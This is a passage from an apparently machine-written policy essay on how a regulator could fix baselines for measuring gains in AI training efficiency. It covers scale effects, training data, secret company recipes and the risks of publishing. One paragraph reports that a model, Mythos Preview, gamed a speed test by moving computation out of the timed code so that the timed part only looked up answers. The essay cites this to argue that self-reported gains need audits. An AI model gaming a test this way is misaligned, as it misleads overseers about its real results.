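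The doubling times of 7 and 13 months that Forethought compares come from the first version of Gundlach's paper. In that version, the gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold at the compute leading developers used, but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. A regulator who based a limit on the 7-month doubling time would expect far more progress from small models than they had shown.

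### A small gain that grows and a large one that shrinks

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) changed one component at a time in two small transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain by comparing numbers of steps instead of FLOP.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
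|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which saves the most computation on very long texts. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when people use the finished model. Both made the smaller model worse but did little harm to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues see this as the pattern of methods that help only at large scale.

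They classify layer normalisation and rotary embeddings as helping at every scale, but both gains fell as the model grew. With a limit of 1.5, a regulator would restrict either change at 50 million parameters but permit it at 110 million. A small baseline can therefore lead a regulator to restrict methods that matter less in large models and to overlook methods that matter more.

These measurements are too rough to support a precise rule, because two model sizes cannot establish a trend and the runs were short. Some of the figures also conflict. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 versus 3.542), so its gain should be above 1 by the study's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

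Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer itself. They took the estimate from translation results in the paper that introduced the transformer, and didn't train any LSTMs themselves. In that paper, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP scored higher on English-to-German translation than the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10^19. Scher and colleagues cite a gain of 7.2 for the same change of architecture. These figures may all be reasonable for the tasks, scales and rival models behind them, so a regulator would have to choose a task, scale and rival model before taking the transformer's gain from the literature.

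### Whether anyone tuned the old architectures properly

The LSTM's disadvantage may come partly from a lack of research on how to scale it. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. They cite stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a cautionary example. Researchers long considered this older, simpler optimizer far worse than Adam for transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small difference once SGD had the right batch size and momentum. When Gundlach and colleagues ran their own tests with the recommended settings, AdamW still had a gain of 1.67 over SGD, and SGD was nearly impossible to scale with batches above 128.

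They reply that their losses and exponents agree well with those of other careful studies. They searched for the learning rate in the same way for every architecture, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size. They consider a full search at all scales infeasible for large models.

This reply is more convincing for the transformer, whose exponent several groups have measured, than for the LSTM. A 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper exponent for transformers, which is some independent support for a real difference. But a 2022 study of translation found little difference in how transformers and partly LSTM-based models improved with more data. Better tuning could therefore reduce the 352 considerably, although it seems unlikely to make the LSTM competitive at large scale.

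Another objection is that the experiments were too small and tested too few innovations. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many newer techniques that the study omits, including Muon and more elaborate mixture-of-experts designs. One of the study's authors replied that it covers only the period up to mid-2023, to match the estimate by Ho and colleagues. That is a fair answer for a historical study, but a regulator would be testing new methods and would have to find out separately whether their gains change with scale.

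Old architectures are neglected, which is a reason to choose an official baseline architecture that many groups still use and tune. A well-tuned LSTM and a carelessly tuned one may differ by a factor of eight, as with dropout, and nobody has a commercial reason to check which one the regulator has.

### Choosing the scales

The small runs in these studies suggest that a regulator should not rely on a single small-scale test. The Chinchilla rule would have looked worthless at 10^19 FLOP, and sparse attention would have looked harmful at 50 million parameters. A designation would have to specify the amounts of compute the regulator uses to train the baseline, the rule for dividing each amount between model size and data, and the scale at which the limit applies.

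The regulator could measure the gain at several affordable scales and extrapolate. Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that researchers can often extrapolate this way, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Experiments of that size may reveal a scale-dependent gain that a university laboratory would miss. If he is right, the official tests would have to grow with the models they are meant to represent.

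Extrapolation also magnifies errors in tuning. Suppose a new method has a gain of 1.10 at 10^19 FLOP and 1.31 at 10^21. If the gain keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 1.70 at 10^24, which is above a limit of 1.5. Suppose better tuning of the baseline at 10^21 FLOP then reduces the gain there to 1.20. The extrapolated gain falls to 1.37, and the method is permitted. The correction is about 8%, much smaller than the 30% difference that two routine settings made in the AdamW search.

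Tuning errors are a less serious problem in larger runs for methods whose gains grow quickly with scale. Forethought points out that even a badly implemented transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. No plausible tuning error could hide a difference of that size. Methods whose gains are close to the size of a plausible tuning error would remain hard to judge at any scale.

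Testing at the scale where developers want to use the method would avoid extrapolation, but the baseline needs more compute than a better method does. To confirm a gain of 1.5 for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the regulator would have to train the baseline with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's draft would prohibit runs above 10^24. Under that cap, the largest run for which anyone could directly confirm such a gain is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

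## What has to be fixed about the training data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every architecture on the same web text, so none of the gains they measured came from better data. Developers change their data constantly, and Epoch AI has suggested that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be improvement in data quality. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the baseline recipe includes a fixed collection of text and, if so, which one.

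### A contest in which only the data changes

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a contest called DCLM in which participants choose the training text and the organisers fix the rest, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun fixes the text, using FineWeb.

The starting pool contains all the pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, collected up to the end of 2022. It holds about 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. In the main track, participants filter a random part of this pool, and in a second track they may add outside sources. They then train a model at one of five scales. The smallest is a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 26 hours on one H100 chip. The largest is a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, barely enough to require approval under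 MIRI's draft agreement.

Each scale has a prescribed architecture, learning rate and batch size. Everyone uses the same tokenizer, and nobody may change the training or evaluation code. The finished model is scored on 53 tests. The main results are its accuracy on MMLU and a core score, which averages 22 tests and is rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. A simple classifier that kept only the best-rated 10% of documents worked best. In comparable runs with 6.9 billion parameters, models trained on four older collections had core scores between 34.2 (C4) and 36.9 (RefinedWeb), while a model trained on text chosen by the new filter scored 41.0. They called the filtered collection DCLM-Baseline, added code and mathematics to it, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. That model scored 64% on MMLU. MAP-Neo,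 the best earlier model trained on public data, had scored 57% with about 1.7 times as much compute.

DCLM was the state of the art for public data in 2024. Li and colleagues themselves list later collections that went further, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes a collection of about a trillion English tokens that outperformed FineWeb-Edu, an earlier filtered collection, in small training runs. DCLM still serves as a point of comparison, for example in *FLUX* (2026), which presents a newer filtering pipeline.

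### How far data alone moves the gain

The smaller runs in the DCLM study give a better measure of the gain from data than its most quoted result. A model trained on about 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat a model of the same size trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on both MMLU and the core score, so switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline cut the compute needed by more than a factor of 2. The most quoted result is that Llama 3 8B used 6.6 times as much compute as the DCLM model for a similar MMLU score, but Meta's recipe also differed in ways other than data, and Llama 3 scored slightly higher, at 66%.

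Gundlach and colleagues read the study as claiming a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline, and they put most older web collections within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They leave data and tokenizer gains out of their own totals because they consider both too uncertain. Even a factor of 3 is twice the limit of 1.5 used in earlier examples, so choosing one ordinary collection over another could change a verdict.

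How much a filter appears to help also depends on how well the fixed recipe is tuned. In Li and colleagues' tests, the filter raised the MMLU score from 25.4% to 29.2% with a low learning rate, and from 25.5% to 38.3% with a higher one. Guessing scores 25%, so the low learning rate hid most of the filter's benefit. Li and colleagues regard better data and better settings as separate improvements that add up. In another experiment, three data collections ranked in the same order under all five settings tried, but a legal limit depends on the size of a gain as well as on the ranking.

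Comparisons with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit, cover a longer period. By Karpathy's account, the largest version processed about 100 billion tokens, and his reproduction on FineWeb-Edu matched it on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with fewer than 30 billion. That is a three- to fourfold reduction in tokens, and for the smallest version the reduction was about tenfold. A more recent model, nanochat, matches GPT-2's core score at about a 600th of the cost. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8 and that cheaper hardware, better training methods and faster software account for the rest, though he stresses that he is no expert.

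### Better text or better use of it

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate progress in training data from progress in model recipes. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with Ultra-FineWeb gave a gain of 12.0, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with OLMo 2's gave a gain of 3.7.

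The two figures multiply to about 44, but Patel and Han estimate the gain from changing both at a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding up their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The gains in compute are evidently not independent. If they measured the factor of 12 with the 2019 recipe, then the OLMo 2 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 on 2025 text. A limit of 1.5 would restrict that recipe if the regulator had frozen the 2019 text, but permit it if the frozen text were from 2025.

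Hans Gundlach instead attributes much of the apparent gain from data in the GPT-2 comparison to how people used the data. OpenAI probably made about ten passes through a small dataset and split its compute poorly between model size and amount of data, whereas the reproductions made a single pass through fresh text. With more text and a better split, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more cheaply without improving the text itself. He estimates the gain from text quality alone at a factor of about 2 to 4.

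But repetition probably does not explain Patel and Han's factor of 12. Their 2019 collection has about 9 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla split at 10^19 FLOP uses about 7 billion, so their models would have repeated almost no text. They also searched for the best division of compute for each combination. Their result seems to reflect the text itself, at least for tiny models and these tests.

This is much less certain for large models. Patel and Han suspect that large models can absorb poor text that would waste the capacity of small ones, and that strict filtering leaves too little text, so developers have to repeat it. They also think newer model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot show.

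The dispute means that a regulator has to name the collection and also state how often the model may train on each document, in what order, and in what mixture with other sources. The effect of a mixture is hard to predict. When Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to C4, the core score rose by 2.2 points, but the same addition to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2 points.

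### Losing the common unit

Validation losses measured on different text aren't directly comparable, because some text is easier to predict and each collection has its own lowest achievable loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of this minimum from about 1.7 to 2.0 for large web collections, and two analyses of the same DeepMind experiments gave 1.69 and 1.8. By the earlier conversion, a fall in loss of 0.05 corresponds to a gain of 1.5, and a laboratory could get that fall just by measuring its loss on slightly more predictable text.

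The regulator could instead measure every model on one fixed validation text, but this would favour training data that resembles that text. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) propose adding a number for data quality to the Chinchilla formula, so that better text directly lowers the compute needed. They tested the idea by adding known amounts of noise to the data, but two real web collections differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows in advance what number to give each one.

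A new tokenizer changes the unit in which loss is measured, even when the text stays the same. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and another into 90, and two models give the whole passage the same probability. If the first model's loss is 3.3 per token, the second model's is 3.67, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, but the tokenizer still affects compute, since a model that reads the same text in fewer tokens needs fewer operations.

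Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that inefficient tokenization can raise training cost by 68%. Byrnes doubts that this applies to normal practice, because he thinks the figure comes from using an English-only tokenizer on text in several languages. Few developers would choose to do that, but a regulator might do it by accident if the official baseline had an English tokenizer and the recipe being tested used German and English text, like that of Soofi S. The tokenizer alone could then push the measured gain past 1.5.

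Test scores are the usual replacement for loss, as in DCLM and in Patel and Han's experiment. They are noisier than loss and depend on the choice of tests. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile did worse than the older text from Reddit links, probably because the Pile includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, while the tests consist of ordinary English prose. Scores also depend on the program that grades the answers. Li and colleagues scored MMLU with two programs, one that compares the probabilities of whole answers and one that compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline did about equally well with the first program, but DCLM-Baseline led by almost 10 points with the second.

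### Text written by stronger models

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), for example, prompts a model to turn web pages into questions and answers, or to rephrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Training on such text can pass some of the writing model's ability to the new model, but the compute that produced that ability is not part of the new model's training run.

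The missing compute can be large. For example, training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If a model with 70 billion parameters generated those tokens, at the usual two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 23 times as much. The small model would look very efficient unless the regulator counted that compute, and perhaps a share of the compute used to train the larger model. Patel and Han did not test machine-written text and consider its value an open question.

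Li and colleagues left out pages from 2023 onwards partly to keep machine-written text out of their pool, but the output of newer models still influenced which older pages stayed in DCLM-Baseline. They trained their best filter to recognise documents that resemble popular explanations on Reddit or the synthetic instructions and answers in OpenHermes 2.5. Using these examples instead of more conventional ones, such as Wikipedia, raised the core score by 3.5 points.

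The contest rules also let participants use models to filter and paraphrase documents, but forbid using paraphrasing to insert text that the model has memorised from elsewhere. A regulator would need a similar rule and people to enforce it, because a reader cannot tell from a rewritten page which facts came from the original.

Web pages from 2026 contain a great deal of machine-written text that nobody has labelled as such. If the regulator replaced its collection with a new crawl each year, this text could improve the baseline even though nobody had found a better training method.

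### Keeping a web collection for years

A frozen baseline needs unchanging text that both the regulator and the laboratories can use. Li and colleagues do not plan to update their pool, because they want results to remain comparable, but they promise to act on takedown requests. Common Crawl, which hosts the pool, also honours deletion requests and periodically removes material. The team matched its files one to one with Common Crawl's so that it can apply the same removals, and it does not plan to maintain outdated versions. The pool can therefore shrink, and a regulator repeating a baseline run from 2024 might not find the same text.

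It is unclear whether long-term storage and sharing would be lawful. Li and colleagues release the pool under an open licence, subject to Common Crawl's terms of use, but that licence cannot grant rights in pages that other people wrote. The pool also contains personal information about people whom the team did not notify. A regulator would probably need explicit legal authority to keep a complete copy, and the law could differ between the countries that had to share it.

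A few scattered deletions would hardly change the baseline's performance. Removals by large publishers could change it more, since they would take out a lot of carefully edited text at once. The regulator could record every removal and rerun the baseline after a large one, as it would after a change of chips. It could also keep a sealed copy of the data and run all tests itself, but then laboratories could not check the results.

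A smaller archive of licensed or public-domain text would avoid many of these difficulties. An archive of 276 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the DCLM pool, would be enough for the largest DCLM run but too small for larger baselines. Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as DCLM-Baseline contains.

### Freezing the data or letting it vary

The regulator could freeze the training text and measure only changes to the rest of the recipe, as the speedrun does. Or it could let laboratories use their own text and compare complete recipes. The table applies both rules to Patel and Han's figures, assuming that the frozen text is the 2019 collection.

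| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain with frozen data | Gain with free data |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Text only | Not measured | 12.0 |
| Both | 3.7 | About 15 |

Freezing the text is much simpler. Validation loss remains usable, the tokenizer can stay fixed, and the archive needs to hold only the baseline's training text. But freezing it would miss most of the gain in the table. A laboratory could improve its data twelvefold without doing any restricted research. This would fit badly with MIRI's draft, which includes data and tokenizers in its definition of frontier methods.

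Letting the text vary closes that gap but also brings a lot of ordinary work under the law. At the 1.4-billion-parameter scale, Li and colleagues raised the core score by 3.4 points, from 20.7 to 24.1, by using a better program to extract text from web pages. Their best filter added 2.7 points at the same scale. A limit on data gains could therefore restrict a tool for reading web pages, or a library's project to digitise its books. An inspector also could not easily tell which collections matter by reading the documents, because Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of little help in choosing training text.

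Testing data may take less compute than testing architectures. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting text, the scores of models with 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores at 412 million and 0.98 with those at 2.8 billion. Small runs thus predicted fairly well which text was better. But these correlations don't establish that the gain stays the same size as models grow, which is what Patel and Han doubt about large models.

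A regulator could also test new methods on frozen text and, separately, new text with a frozen recipe. DCLM is a working example of the second test. Multiplying the two results would overstate the total gain, as it does in Patel and Han's case, where the product is 44 and the real gain is 15. The regulator would therefore still have to train the complete new recipe once. Without that run, a limit of 20 on the total gain would restrict a combination whose real gain was 15.

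## When the best recipes are company secrets

Testing a complete recipe, including its data, requires someone to share it, and the leading companies keep theirs secret. A public baseline may therefore be much weaker than what a company's own engineers use.

### What developers publish

Few developers publish as much about their training as those of Soofi S or OLMo 2. For closed models, outsiders often don't know even how much compute went into training, which they need to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. In a May 2026 table of models, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, at 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and rates both estimates as confident. It marks its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as speculative, and has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

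In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the published recipes for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose them because they were the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. He found 36 methods used in pretraining, the long main phase of training on text, and traced each to the paper that introduced it.

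| Kind of method | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading training over many chips | 9 | Pipeline parallelism, ZeRO |
| Architecture | 8 | The transformer, rotary embeddings |
| Cheaper or faster calculation | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit arithmetic |
| Changes to the training process | 6 | AdamW, predicting several tokens at once |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Byte-pair encoding, removing duplicate lines |
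| Scaling laws | 2 | The Chinchilla rule |

By this count, Llama 3 used 24 of the methods and DeepSeek-V3 used 17, with only five in common. The published state of the art at the end of 2024 therefore included at least two quite different recipes. A regulator could pick one or try to combine them, but a combination might do worse than either because methods from one recipe may not work well with methods from the other.

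Thirteen of the 36 methods save time or memory by doing the same mathematics more efficiently. They don't change what the model learns from each batch, so their benefits would hardly show up under a limit set in FLOP.

The list also shows that naming a recipe's methods leaves out much of the recipe. Only four entries concern data or tokenization, and none is a collection of text, although Patel and Han found that in small models the choice of text mattered more than the model recipe. Like a list of approved techniques, it names methods but doesn't give their settings. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop each method but left estimating the compute each one saves to future work. He also left out post-training, and the papers he used mostly report experiments that succeeded. A regulator who started from this list would still have to find the data, tune the settings and measure the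 gains.

### What the lag of open models measures

The gap between open and closed models is the most obvious indirect evidence of how good the secret recipes are. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score.

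The true lag between open and closed models may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public tests, and closed companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

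Converting months into a compute-equivalent gain requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, four months corresponds to a factor of 1.4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. At those rates, four months corresponds to a factor of 2.5 to 3.9. The estimate is uncertain, and the paper's overall guess for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

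This conversion assumes that the whole lag comes from worse recipes, which is probably false. A closed company may be ahead because it used more compute, has better post-training or owns text that nobody else has. In Epoch AI's table, the open model Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-5 scores 150.0 with about eleven times as much compute. Taken literally, these figures mean the open developer had a much more efficient recipe, but Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, the GPT-5 compute figure is speculative, and the two scores are well within each other's margins of error. Developers of open models may also have trained on text written by stronger closed models.

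The lag is useful evidence about how soon a capability becomes widely available, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a company's recipe is 1.4 or 4 times as efficient as the public one, or more efficient at all.

### A speedup of 52 times over what?

Companies publish some measurements of research progress, but the baseline can make a measurement almost useless for this purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The system card for Mythos Preview, which documents the model's tests and risks, also gives average speedups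 of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6, two models in between.

If the 52-fold speedup were read as a compute-equivalent gain, it would be about seven times as large as the gain that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer. Much of the speedup comes from how slow the starting code is. A skilled researcher can make that code 4 times as fast in only four to eight hours, so it must be far from good practice. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and should not be read as a real-world training speedup. The company uses the test to compare its models with one another and with a person, and slow starting code does not harm that comparison as long as it stays the same.

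Measured gains look different when the starting code is already good, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR concluded in July 2026 that a 1% improvement now takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record. METR then gave AI agents the record recipe from March 2026, which trains in about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips. Claude Opus 4.8 made the recipe about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their recipes. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's, because some tricks were fitted too closely to the exact target loss.

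The comparison between 52 and 1.015 is loose because Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are different models and the two tasks differ. Still, the main reason for the difference is probably how much room for improvement the starting code left. Fable's gain of 1.21 on the speedrun's optimizer track, also from a fairly well-tuned recipe, is much closer to METR's figures than to 52.

The speedup also doesn't show how Claude's code compares with the best code Anthropic's engineers have. If the engineers' code for the same small job were 40 times as fast as the starting code, Mythos Preview's code would be 1.3 times as fast as theirs. If their code were 60 times as fast, Mythos Preview's would be slower, at 0.87 times their speed. Even the 1.3 would be a gain only in running time on a small model, and it might come entirely from code that runs the same mathematics faster.

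Self-reported gains also need an audit because a model can score well without doing what the test is meant to measure. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the calculation out of the timed part of the program, so that part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the runs in which its checks found such problems and had people verify the highest scores. A regulator who accepted companies' own measurements would rely on checks like these without seeing them.

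### A private lead in the official measurements

A made-up example shows how a secret lead affects a legal limit. A company's recipe is 3 times as efficient as a well-tuned public baseline, and the company finds a method that improves it by another factor of 1.2. Meanwhile, an outside group starting from the public baseline rediscovers one of the methods the company already uses. That method alone improves efficiency by a factor of 1.6.

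| Recipe | Compute to reach the target loss (FLOP) | Gain over the public baseline | Gain over the company's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public baseline | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Company's current recipe | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Company's recipe with the new method | 0.83 × 10^21 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Outsider's recipe with the rediscovered method | 1.88 × 10^21 | 1.6 | 0.53 |

With a limit of 1.5 and the public baseline, the company's modest adjustment has an official gain of 3.6, but the company was already over the limit before making it. The outside group is also over the limit, at 1.6, even though its recipe doesn't advance the frontier and still needs almost twice as much compute as the company's.

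The outside group could not have known that it was repeating the company's work. Only the company knows, and it has good reason to keep quiet, because saying so would show competitors that the method works at large scale.

Such rediscoveries are likely to be common. About half of the methods in Barnett's catalogue needed little hardware, and AI models are getting better at rediscovering unpublished methods. Before Mythos Preview's release, Anthropic had outside partners test it on a machine learning problem with no published solution. The model found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find those four. They add that the problem was well defined and easy to check, unlike many research problems.

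Newer methods may be harder to rediscover. The experiments behind DeepSeek's more compact form of attention, published in 2024, used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as those in the original transformer paper. Barnett found that, among methods whose experiments used significant compute, the compute used rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But his figures are for the compute researchers actually used, and a group with less available could probably rediscover the methods with less.

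Whether the verdict on the outside group is a mistake depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to slow the most capable systems, the verdict is pointless, because the frontier hasn't moved. But Scher and colleagues also worry about people who train below the monitored threshold with ever better methods. Given that worry, a factor of 1.6 that becomes available to everyone matters even if one company has had it for a year. On that view, the public baseline is right for measuring the outside group's gains but misleading for the company's.

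### Three places to keep the baseline

The baseline could be public, it could be the strongest recipe, held in confidence by the regulator, or each company could declare its own. No regulator appears to have tried to set a baseline under these conditions, so the effects of each design have to be inferred. The table applies the three designs to the example, assuming that the confidential baseline is the company's current recipe and that the outside group has declared the public recipe as its baseline.

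| Case | Public baseline | Confidential baseline | Declared baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company repeats its current recipe | 3.0, restricted | 1.0, permitted | 1.0, permitted |
| Company adds its new method | 3.6, restricted | 1.2, permitted | 1.2, permitted |
| Outsider rediscovers one method | 1.6, restricted | 0.53, permitted | 1.6, restricted |
| Outsider rediscovers the whole recipe | 3.0, restricted | 1.0, permitted | 3.0, restricted |

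**A public baseline** is the only one that anyone with enough chips can rerun and check. A competitor who thinks it is badly tuned can demonstrate this, as Wen and colleagues did with the GPT-3 recipe. It favours developers whose own recipes are close to it, such as universities and the makers of open models. A company far ahead would want to test its new method separately, by adding it to the public baseline, where the gain might be only 1.2. If the regulator agreed, the company could exceed the limit by combining methods approved one at a time. The baseline contains no secrets, but competitors could learn from the official results how far ahead the company is, for example from a published gain of 3.6.

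**A confidential baseline** would come from recipes that companies had to submit to the regulator, and only the regulator's staff and a few cleared reviewers could check it. Anthropic set a small precedent in the system card for Mythos Preview. It noticed that its models' capabilities had begun to rise faster, and concluded that human research, not help from AI, explained the gains it could identify. It called the details "research-sensitive" and gave them only to external reviewers, conceding that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Anthropic chose what those reviewers received, whereas a regulator would need the complete recipe, the right to demand it and enough compute to run it.

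Under this design, the leading company's everyday work would pass, and so would the work of everyone behind it. The outside group could go from the public baseline to a recipe almost 4.5 times as efficient without taking a single restricted step. That is a serious defect in a law that is supposed to keep training below the threshold from becoming more powerful, and it gets worse as the secret lead grows.

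The regulator would also hold the industry's most valuable recipes in one place, where a single theft could expose them all. Its answers to applicants could leak information too. If the regulator tells the outside group that its gain is 0.53, the group can multiply that by its own 1.88 × 10^21 FLOP and learn that the secret recipe needs 1.0 × 10^21. An answer of "permitted" would reveal only that the secret recipe is more than 1.07 times as efficient as the public one. Testing single methods inside the secret recipe would reveal the most, because a method that adds nothing there is probably already in the recipe. An applicant could submit published techniques one after another and gradually work out the contents. The regulator would leak least by testing whole recipes and announcing only the verdict.

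**Declared baselines** would spare companies from handing over their recipes. Each company would fix its recipe on a set date, and inspectors would test later methods against it on the company's premises. The company could deposit a digital fingerprint of the code so that inspectors would notice any later change. Competitors could not check any of this and would have to trust that the declared recipe was the one the company really used.

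This design favours whoever is ahead on the day of the declaration. With the same limit of 1.5, the company may go from 3.0 to 4.5 times the efficiency of the public baseline, while the outsider has to stop at 1.5 times. A start-up without its own recipe would presumably have to begin from the public baseline. If a researcher changed jobs, a technique that was routine at the old company could count as restricted research at the new one.

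Announcing the rule could also temporarily speed up the research it is meant to slow, because companies would have a strong reason to improve their recipes before the deadline. If the company in the example improved its recipe from 3.0 to 3.5 before declaring it, its ceiling would rise from 4.5 to 5.25.

Declared baselines look like the easiest of the three to introduce because they require the least trust between companies, but they would be much harder to use between governments. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a credible pause requires settling who adjudicates. It also notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A recipe is even easier to conceal because it fits in a few files. A government that could not see a foreign company's declared recipe could not verify a reported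 gain of 1.2.

### Why publishing a better baseline is risky

Suppose the regulator updates its public baseline by publishing the company's recipe. The measurements become sensible. The company's new method now has a measured gain of 1.2, and the outside group's rediscovery no longer looks like a breakthrough. But everyone who used the old public recipe can now reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

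The compute thresholds in MIRI's draft would then be too high, just as they would be if newer techniques were added to the approved list. If the factor of 3 also holds at larger scales, the regulator would have to lower the threshold for approval from 10^22 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^21. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, can perform that much computation in under two and a half days.

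Publication is also practically irreversible. METR notes that Muon, which started in the speedrun, is now widely used. Recipes now spread through AI models as well. When METR started agents from an older speedrun record of about five minutes, it found that the agents' training data was contaminated with material relevant to the task. A model that has learned a published recipe can apply it for anyone who asks, including people who would never have read the original.

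Keeping the old baseline also has drawbacks, as the speedrun's history shows. One compromise is to add a method to the baseline only after somebody else has published it. The regulator would then not spread any new methods, but the baseline would always be behind the best company recipes. If it were four months behind, those recipes would be 1.4 to 3.9 times as efficient, based on the rough conversion from the open-model lag. Under a limit of 1.5, a company could just about continue its ordinary work at the low end of that range, but not at the high end.

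Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue, so a ban on publishing prohibited research could leave the regulator with few new methods to add to the baseline, which would then slowly become fixed.

The regulator could instead publish only the baseline's results, as a curve showing how much compute it needs to reach each loss. Laboratories could then calculate their own gains without seeing the recipe, as long as everyone measured loss on the same text. Independent laboratories with secure access could rerun the recipe periodically to confirm the curve. This seems the least bad way to update a baseline, though everyone would still learn how much improvement is possible. Knowing that a threefold gain exists may make it much easier for a group with capable AI agents to find it.

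Delaying publication would also reduce the damage. Open models now match closed ones after roughly four to seven months, so a recipe published after two years might contain little that others hadn't already found or replaced. But if the law succeeded in slowing research, fewer people would have rediscovered the methods by then, and publishing them would give away more.

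## How export controls and the EU AI Act revise technical limits

United States export controls require a licence to sell computers above a certain performance limit to some countries. Over many years, the government has had to raise this limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

### The computer thresholds

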